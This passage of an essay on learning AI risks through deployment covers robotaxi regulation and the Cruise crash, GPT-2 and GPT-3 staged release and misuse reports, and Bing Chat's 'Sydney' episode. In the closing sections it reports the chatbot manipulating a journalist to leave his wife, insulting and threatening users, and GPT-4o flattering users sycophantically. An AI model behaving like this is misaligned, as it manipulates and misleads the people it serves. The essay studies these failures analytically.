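4. After another 50,000 miles of testing, this time without a driver, it may apply to serve the public. Every car needs a recorder that saves the sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. The company goes on reporting its miles, collisions and system failures, along with any cars that get stuck in a traffic lane.

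A company also needs permission from California's utilities commission to charge for driverless rides. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions without shutting it down. Regulators can therefore stop a robotaxi service more easily than most AI products, even after it opens to the public.

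The mileage minimums are low. If a fleet completes the minimum 100,000 miles across both kinds of testing without a crash, the rare-failure formula gives 95% confidence only that it crashes less than once in about 33,000 miles. American drivers have a reported crash about once in 526,000 miles. The minimum testing will expose a very bad system, but for any other system the DMV has to rely on the safety case and its own judgement. The DMV must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", but the rules do not define the term, as the law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

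In October 2026 the California DMV (2026) listed 26 companies with permits to test with a safety driver. Only Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was selling driverless rides in the state, according to The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Tesla also sells rides there, but it operates under the kind of permit a limousine firm holds and doesn't have to file any of the safety reports that Waymo must file with the utilities commission. A staged system produces evidence only about the companies that must go through its stages.

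### How many miles would be enough

In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. They used the rare-failure formula, with miles in place of conversations. American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

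The figure of 275 million miles is a lower bound because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of none. A fleet twice as safe would pass about 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe about 74%, so the test would fail many fleets that are at least as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for a death rate near the human one to be estimated to within 20%. It would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars, to have an 80% chance of proving that it is 20% safer than human drivers.

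Test fleets drive far less than these distances. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), all the companies testing in the state drove a combined total of just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. At that pace they would take about 30 years to reach 275 million miles, and the total would mix the records of many different systems.

It would also mix different versions of each system. The formula assumes that the death rate is the same in every mile, but a company that updates its software has, strictly speaking, a new system with an unknown rate. If one fleet drove all 9 million miles and received new software every three months, each version would cover 2.25 million miles, enough to show only that its death rate was less than about 120 times the human one. Miles from earlier versions are still evidence if the update changed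 little that matters for safety, but engineers have to establish that by other means, such as replaying old drives in simulation. California's rules address part of the problem by requiring extra test miles for certain listed changes, such as a new level of automation. The human death rate used for comparison has also fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so they are easier to study. Proving a 20% improvement would still take 161 million miles. But if a fleet injured 82% fewer people than human drivers do, a trial of about 8 million miles would have roughly a 90% chance of showing that it was safer, according to a Poisson calculation. One well-funded company could drive that far in a limited trial, but it would have to do so without safety drivers, because they prevent many of the crashes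 the trial is meant to count.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that companies cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other methods, including simulation, staged scenarios and pilot studies. They add that even with these methods, it may not be possible to establish safety before public use. This is a strong argument for a fairly moderate version of the view that AI must be used before its harms can be known. They describe pilot studies as a possibly essential step before widespread use, and want regulators to revise the rules as results come in.

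### Deploying before the cars are nearly perfect

A year later RAND published an argument for not waiting, Kalra and Groves's *The Enemy of Good* (2017). It compares allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the difference with two possible futures. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Earlier introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran.

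These results come from a model and depend heavily on the assumed delay. In the two futures above, public driving makes the cars nearly perfect only five years sooner, in 2035 instead of 2040. The rest of the gain comes from people adopting the cars sooner. So the example illustrates the harm of withholding a product that is already better than the alternative more than it illustrates the value of learning from use.

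That leaves the question of how anyone would know that it is better. By the formula in Kalra's earlier study, a fleet would have to drive about 51 billion miles for an 80% chance of confirming a 10% lower death rate. RAND's article admits that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. A regulator who adopted the 10% rule would be acting on a guess about the very number the rule depends on. Kalra herself thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because public anger after one crash could stop the whole industry. (Her husband was then president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.)

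Critics also object that other road users never agreed to take part. Pedestrians have no say in which cars use their streets, unlike passengers who choose a driverless taxi or volunteers who sign up for a drug trial. Cities have little say either, because California's rules require a company to notify local authorities of the roads and dates but not to get their permission. In August 2023 the utilities commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to sell rides in San Francisco at all hours, although city officials objected.

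Defenders can reply that nobody asks pedestrians about new human drivers either, and that human drivers killed more than 37,000 people on American roads in 2016. This is a good answer to a demand for individual consent, but it is less convincing about fairness, because RAND adds up lives saved over fifty years while the people on the street in the first years bear the risk of an immature system. If the cars are already safer for pedestrians than the traffic they replace, pedestrians have little to complain about. The objection is strongest while companies are still driving on public roads to find out whether the cars are safer.

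### The Cruise collision

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. It braked but ran her over, then stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

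A human driver might well have hit her too, but the car's second movement was a fault specific to the driverless system. Exponent, a consultancy that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time, but the software did not track them.

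Cruise had by then driven several million miles without anyone at the wheel. It later estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Over 100,000 test miles, the chance of such a collision is between 0.1% and 1%, so ordinary test driving was very unlikely to reveal the fault.

A closed-track test with a dummy under the car could have revealed the danger of letting the car move after a collision. A design review could perhaps have done so too, because reviewers would have had an obvious reason to ask where the person was. The problem was harder to spot beforehand than it looks now, and Cruise's engineers had thousands of other situations to think about. But drivers have trapped people under cars for as long as there have been cars, so someone could have imagined this harm. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November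 and changed the software so that they would stay put after certain collisions.

Cruise's conduct afterwards damaged the company as much as the fault did. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed its officials the next day ended with the first stop. They learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full footage on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown them the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video to officials but had internet trouble, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

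On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers. It halted driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

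The DMV suspended the permits within 22 days of the collision, though it lacked the full video for half that time. That is quick compared with most regulation. But the company with the most to lose from the most important evidence was also the one holding it, and a less conspicuous injury might never have come to a second agency's attention.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has since provided the kind of evidence that RAND thought test fleets could not. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June of that year and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

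Waymo counts crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault, and divides them by the miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. To calculate the same rate for human drivers, its researchers use police crash records and estimates of total traffic in the places where the cars operate. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and adjust for injuries not reported to the police.

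The comparison with human drivers is imperfect. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard. Robotaxis between fares have no passengers to injure, and Waymo chooses where and in what weather its cars operate. But these factors could explain the whole 82% difference only if they overstated the comparable human rate more than fivefold, which seems unlikely. For injuries on city streets, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver.

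The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's 270 million miles is about the distance required by RAND's simplest test, but that test allows no deaths, and Waymo's cars were in at least two fatal crashes in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car ran into a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and then another vehicle struck him. The Waymo doesn't seem to have been at fault in either crash, but both deaths count because RAND's human rate includes every death, whoever caused it. With two deaths, the distance needed for the same conclusion rises to about 578 million miles. RAND's rate is also a national one that includes rural roads, which makes it a poor benchmark for a fleet that has driven mostly in cities. Waymo's cars may well kill fewer people than human drivers do, but its mileage isn't yet enough to establish that.

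An average can also hide a particular fault, especially one that has not yet hurt anybody. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that in November 2026 the DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones on two Bay Area freeways, and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so these incidents would not appear in its injury statistics. Most of the 270 million miles were also on city streets, because Waymo opened freeways to the public only in late 2025.

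The restriction of November 11 covers both public service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In effect, the DMV moved Waymo back from the fourth step to the second on freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the restriction stays in force until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It was the company's second freeway pause of the year. City rides and freeway tests with trained staff in the cars continued, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

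Waymo has also recalled its software several times. In December 2023 two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. The software had wrongly predicted the path of the pickup, which a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. In late 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 cars because they might pass stopped school buses. The school district in Austin had reported about 20 such cases, some after Waymo's first attempt at a fix. By the end of November 2026 Waymo had issued two more recalls on the same day, and Carscoops reported that one of them still had no remedy.

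### What needed a public road

Companies could have found nearly all of these faults without carrying paying passengers. A company can put cones across a closed road, park a school bus with its lights flashing or have a patrol car weave across the lanes. Construction zones, school buses and traffic stops are ordinary parts of driving, and California requires companies to certify that their cars are designed to obey the traffic laws. A test track cannot easily reproduce the variety of real closures, with their missing cones and contradictory signs. A car might pass ten staged closures and still fail at a real one on Route 101. That is a reason to drive many miles past real roadworks with a safety driver, who can take over when the car makes a mistake.

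The towed pickup is a better example of a problem that engineers were likely to discover only on the road. Few would think to test a pickup being towed backwards and at an angle. Once they had seen one, they could simulate it as often as they liked. A test fleet with safety drivers could also have come across one, but it might have had to drive a very long way first.

Track tests cannot establish an injury rate, because the rate depends on how often each situation arises on real streets and on what other drivers do. Measuring it requires driving in real traffic with nobody at the wheel, but not millions of customers. A limited fleet could establish an advantage as large as Waymo's in about 8 million miles, and Waymo has driven more than thirty times that far. For deaths, no trial of a manageable size is enough. Statistical proof that the cars kill fewer people requires hundreds of millions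 of miles on public roads, so in this case extensive public use does have to come first.

A regulator can decide without that proof, as California's did. It had some evidence from testing, could watch for near misses as well as crashes, and could take the cars off the road within days. Driverless taxis are unusually well suited to learning from public use because the harm is mostly sudden and visible, the cars record what happened, and a single company controls each fleet. These advantages don't undo an injury, however, and the woman injured in San Francisco was neither a customer nor a volunteer.

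## GPT-2 and GPT-3: release in stages and the misuse that followed

A language model that works perfectly can still do harm if its user is a swindler or a propagandist, whereas a driverless car does harm mostly through its own mistakes. The developer of a language model therefore has to guess how people will use it. OpenAI published such a guess in 2019, when it announced a text generator called GPT-2, and it has since published a good deal about how people used its later models.

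### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The model could continue a given opening for about a page in plausible prose, though good samples usually took a few tries and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI listed four misuses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abusive or fake content on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI added that there might be others it could not yet anticipate. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published only a much smaller version.

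In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, in which it would publish larger and larger versions and look at the effects after each. The versions differed in their number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the project, describes the gaps between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits.

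| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score from readers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | none published |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied the larger models before their release. The Cornell team had earlier found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and showed that it could then produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of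 Texas at Austin studied how well software could recognise GPT-2's text after the model had been trained further.

Machine-written text proved difficult to recognise. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, with a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be wrong.

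When OpenAI published the full model in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It also noted that readers found the full model's output barely more convincing than that of the version already available. Misuse could have gone unnoticed, because people who download a model can run it in private, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Withholding the model had also become less useful. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models.

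OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages of increasing model size, and each version went to the whole public at once. Nobody could take back a published version, so OpenAI could only decline to publish the next size. The studies that informed its final decision, such as the credibility survey and the propaganda experiment, took place with selected partners and did not depend on public use.

Many researchers at the time thought OpenAI's caution was excessive, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had also released a text generator in stages, praised the intent but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

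### What two years of GPT-3 taught OpenAI

GPT-3, a far more capable successor, reached its first outside users in June 2020 through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends text to OpenAI's computers and receives text back, but the customer never holds the model. OpenAI (2020) said it chose this arrangement to bring in revenue, to serve small firms that could not afford to run so large a model themselves, and to be able to respond to misuse. With a published model, it wrote, "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

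At first developers had to join a waiting list for access, and OpenAI reviewed each application built on GPT-3 before it could go live. Reviewers asked who would use the application and how freely those users could generate text, since one that produces unlimited text on any subject is easier to abuse than one with a narrow purpose. The waiting list ended on November 18, 2021, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). GPT-3 therefore spent about 17 months in something close to controlled deployment.

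In March 2022, OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that deployment had enriched its understanding "far more than would have been possible through research alone". It had prepared mostly for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malware. But it went on to stop hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. It gave two examples of misuse it had underrated, which were spam for dubious medical products and the acting out of racist fantasies.

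OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output as a safeguard, because people had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier propaganda campaigns. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts, and found that the cap had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. It came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger, because they can make misleading material look popular.

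The available tests were also inadequate. Some academic benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measured one narrow thing, such as gender stereotypes about occupations, while others grouped every kind of offensive text together as "toxicity". Some relied on multiple-choice questions, although the danger lay in what the model wrote freely. Others used prompts unlike those that customers typed. The benchmarks also missed types of output, such as erotic content, that tended to accompany misuse. OpenAI built new measures and classifiers (programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden kinds), and also used the classifiers to clean the training data.

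This is good evidence that use teaches developers things they would otherwise miss, but mostly about how common each misuse was. Medical spam is a kind of spam, which was already on the February 2019 list, and OpenAI had given abusive language as a reason for withholding GPT-2. The company says it failed to anticipate some misuses altogether, but it doesn't say which. A better estimate of frequency helps whoever decides where to assign moderators, but it is less likely to change a decision about whether to release the model at all.

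Most of this learning also did not require use by the general public. GPT-3 was behind a waiting list for all but the last few months of the period, and the finding about long texts came from a pilot with a few customers. The GPT-3 record therefore supports the moderate claim, that controlled deployment reveals what laboratories miss, much better than the demanding claim that public use is necessary.

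OpenAI also reported hundreds of offenders without saying how many users it had or how many of the offenders were propagandists, so nobody outside the company can tell whether influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion) were rare or just hard to catch. A competent propagandist tries to look like an ordinary customer, and so is harder to spot than somebody advertising miracle cures through an API.

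### Iterative deployment as a doctrine

By early 2025 OpenAI had turned this experience into a general theory. It had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a single jump. In such a "discontinuous" world, developers can practice for the jump only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives this as the reason for withholding GPT-2, and describes the caution as "outsized" relative to the model's apparent power. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an earlier wording, "disproportionate".

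OpenAI now believes that the world is "continuous", with AGI as one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems. In this view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" because developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one in use, and the public has time to adjust. The argument has some force, since the classifiers that OpenAI built after watching people misuse GPT-3 could help protect its successors, and a company that kept every model secret until AGI would confront an unprepared public with a much larger change. If the risks of a future system become unacceptable, OpenAI may instead test it in a secure setting or restrict it to trusted users.

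Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and helped write both the GPT-2 announcement and the 2022 account, objected to OpenAI's version of this history. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each. He added that none of the caution rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly. He feared that the new account set up a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models until somebody produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

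OpenAI's own documents mostly support him. The February 2019 announcement cites the risks of spam, fake news and impersonation, and does not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. A year before the disputed post, OpenAI (2024) told an American government agency that seeing no significant misuse at the earlier stages had given it the confidence to publish GPT-2 in full. This was in effect iterative deployment, though not under that name. In the company's favour, its first announcement withheld the model without promising later stages, and staged release became the stated plan three months later.

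GPT-2's harmlessness does not prove that OpenAI was too cautious. A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never comes, provided that the danger was plausible and the precaution did little harm. Here the main drawback was that researchers who wanted the full model had to wait nine months. The blogger thezvi makes the same argument and adds that OpenAI was testing its fears while it could still switch the model off. However, OpenAI could not switch off a model once it had published the files.

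Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later compared forecasts about AI to bets on a financial market, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes the comparison and notes that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20. If the fears of 2019 were correct but early, withholding GPT-2 could not have delayed the danger for long.

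The weakest assumption behind iterative deployment is that each new model will differ only slightly from the last. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Fortune that the approach works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He added that OpenAI's future systems may differ greatly from its past ones. To thezvi, some past models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, already look like jumps. He also expects that new abilities could defeat existing safeguards and make their failure more dangerous. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

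Like any trial and error, the doctrine also assumes that society can survive the mistakes, as it survived medical spam. A developer who follows it therefore needs some idea, before each release, of how bad the worst outcome could be. According to thezvi, iterative deployment is good only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop.

OpenAI also makes money by releasing its models, and revenue was the first reason it gave for the GPT-3 interface. thezvi thinks the case for iterative deployment is mainly a business one that, for now, happens to coincide with the safety case. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public".

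A conclusion that is profitable for OpenAI may still be correct, but OpenAI also holds the records of misuse and decides which of them to publish, much as Cruise held the video of its collision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a partial remedy, a neutral board that would choose who gets early access to a new model. Outside auditors could then publish unflattering results without fear that the developer would deny them access to its next model.

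### The misuse record of 2025 and 2026

Since early 2024 OpenAI has published regular reports on the people it bans. The June 2025 report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), covers ten cases, including scams, comment spam, covert influence attempts and deceptive employment schemes. The October edition, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes criminals and hackers who added AI to their existing routines instead of inventing new ones. Some used several models for one operation, so no single developer saw all of it. In its coverage, the news site CyberScoop said that using AI to speed up established hacking methods was a long-running theme. By February 2026 the scammers described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) were using ChatGPT to write livelier messages in more natural English.

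The propaganda that OpenAI had feared in 2019 later appeared. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. In August the company exposed a Russian campaign built around a fake think tank, though the campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

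OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, describes two larger operations. An Iranian group had placed almost 100 articles under false names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A Russian group had set up a sham research centre in Latin America, and OpenAI rated this operation Category 5, higher than any other it has disrupted. Yet the Russian group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to its superiors. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees, who apparently did not know who was paying them, produced much of the centre's published research.

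People did attempt the misuses listed in 2019, but several years later, and text generators did less of the work than predicted. The list included propaganda, impersonation, spam, phishing and abuse, and OpenAI had foreseen malware by the time it released Codex. It became clear only through use how common each misuse was and how offenders combined AI with ordinary websites, hired staff and rival models. Nobody seems to have predicted that propagandists would want help with office paperwork, but regulators could have done their job without knowing this.

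Official findings on hacking show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026).

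Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen about eightfold. AI use is suspected in many of the cases. On December 5 the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, according to Newsweek.

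Experts had forecast AI-assisted hacking for years, so ignorance of the danger cannot explain its growth. The speed of that growth was harder to foresee, because testers can measure in a laboratory whether a model can break into a computer, but not how many people will ask it to do so.

### Interfaces can close, but published weights cannot

The British centre also reported that the attackers relied on cheap open models or on illicitly resold access to other models. Developers' threat reports cover only the accounts a company can see, and nobody keeps such records for a model that runs on the attacker's own machine. Misuse of open-weight models is therefore likely to be the least documented kind, as well as the hardest to stop.

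When a company that hosts a model learns of a problem, it can add a filter, replace the model with a safer version, limit how much each customer generates, ban an account or shut the service down. OpenAI, for example, worked with Microsoft to cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It told the American government in 2024 that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the developer. Someone who has the weights can also often remove the built-in safeguards.

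Control through an interface is still imperfect. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the Russian propagandists of October 2026 used software that disguised their location. An earlier Russian group came back after a ban. A restricted release can also become an open one before the developer intends. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

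Open weights also make a model easier to study. Researchers can examine its internals, and independent auditors can test it without the developer's permission, so outsiders may well find faults that a company would miss or keep quiet about. But once the weights are published, neither the developer nor a regulator can withdraw them, so outsiders can only warn people about what they find. The evidence for deciding whether to publish therefore has to come from earlier stages.

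A developer that keeps a new model behind an interface gains some time, but not much, before open-weight models catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six. For hacking ability, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). These are averages over tests, and an open model may catch up sooner in one skill than in another. A developer that withholds a stronger model from the public entirely may gain somewhat more time, especially if its rivals learn by copying models already on sale.

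OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 and kept GPT-3 behind a waiting list for 17 months. If a developer followed either schedule today, an open model of similar ability would probably appear before the last stage ended. A few months may be enough for software companies to repair flaws that a new model has found, or for testers to check whether it helps with weapons, but not for most research on how a model affects society, which *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates will take several weeks to years. Once an open equivalent exists, a developer that discovers a serious danger can still close its own service, but people can download a model with the same dangerous ability elsewhere.

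## Bing Chat and GPT-4o: harms that appeared in conversation with the public

A chatbot can harm somebody who only wanted to talk, and developers find that harder to plan for than deliberate misuse by spammers and propagandists. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and within days it had urged a journalist to leave his wife. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it began to praise almost anything its users proposed. Both companies had tested their products and missed the problem, so these two releases are probably the best evidence that some harms appear only in public use.

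### Long conversations with Bing

According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), staff at Microsoft and OpenAI began red teaming GPT-4, the model behind the chatbot, in late summer 2022. They tried to provoke it into harmful output. Other teams later attacked the finished product, and another group used it without hostile intent. Microsoft also automated some of the testing. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results.

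The preview opened on February 7, 2023, to people from a waiting list. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, talked to the chatbot for two hours and asked about its "shadow self", the part of a personality that people repress. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist*, recounts that it called itself Sydney, wrote that it loved him and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. Whenever he changed the subject, it returned to love. Roose wrote in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) that it also described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation. Other testers reported that it had got the date wrong and accused them of lying when they corrected it.

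Microsoft blamed the length of the conversations. It wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that after 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or slip into a tone nobody had designed. In long sessions, the model seemed to mix up which question it was answering, and it tended to mirror the user's tone. Microsoft added that building such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, went further, telling Roose that these were things that "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*).

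On February 17, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its answer. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, the post announcing the limits, reports that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft raised the limits to 6 and 60 a few days later, and to 30 and 300 by June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

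Microsoft's defence fits the moderate claim, that controlled deployment is enough, better than the demanding one. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that its staff would not typically find such long sessions in internal testing, and that it was running a preview with a limited set of testers precisely to find them. The preview found them within days, before Bing's chatbot was open to everyone.

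Scott's bolder claim is hard to accept. A random sample of 500 conversations from the preview would have had a better than 99% chance of including at least one with 50 or more messages. Not every long conversation went wrong, and Microsoft had no such sample before the preview, but its testers could have held long conversations themselves. It seems not to have occurred to them that anyone would spend two hours discussing feelings with a search engine. Microsoft did learn this from the preview, since its first-week post describes "social entertainment" as a use it had not fully envisioned.

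Some critics thought the company should have waited. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that products should stay in the lab until developers have fully tested them and made them safe. But running the same tests for longer would not have helped if none of them included a long personal conversation.

### The complaints from India

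Microsoft had already tested the chatbot on users abroad. Willison (2023) noted in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* that a user in India complained about a rude chatbot called Sydney on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch. When she warned that she might report the chatbot, it allegedly replied that nobody would believe her and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they closely resemble those Roose and others received three months later.

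Another user wrote on the forum that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the complaint was about. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, tweeted in February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

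Controlled deployment had therefore produced the evidence, but the evidence did not reach anyone who could act on it. Gans assumes in his model that such evidence will reach those people.

In Microsoft's defence, a few forum posts are easy to miss among a year of conversations, and much easier to find once a newspaper has described the fault. The company said that its Indian tests had used "earlier models", which might have behaved differently from the one it released in February.

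The second defence has weakened. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, which found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 itself on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 but later confirmed it. Microsoft therefore had a chance to observe the new model with real users before the preview, though this does not prove that GPT-4 wrote the replies on the forum.

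Hostile chatbots were already a known kind of failure. In 2016, Microsoft released a bot called Tay on Twitter and took it offline in less than a day, after it began posting racist and sexist messages.

### How an update made ChatGPT flatter its users

The fault in GPT-4o was sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to side with its users or praise them even when they are wrong or about to do something dangerous. On April 29, 2025, OpenAI published a short account of what had happened, and three days later it published a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

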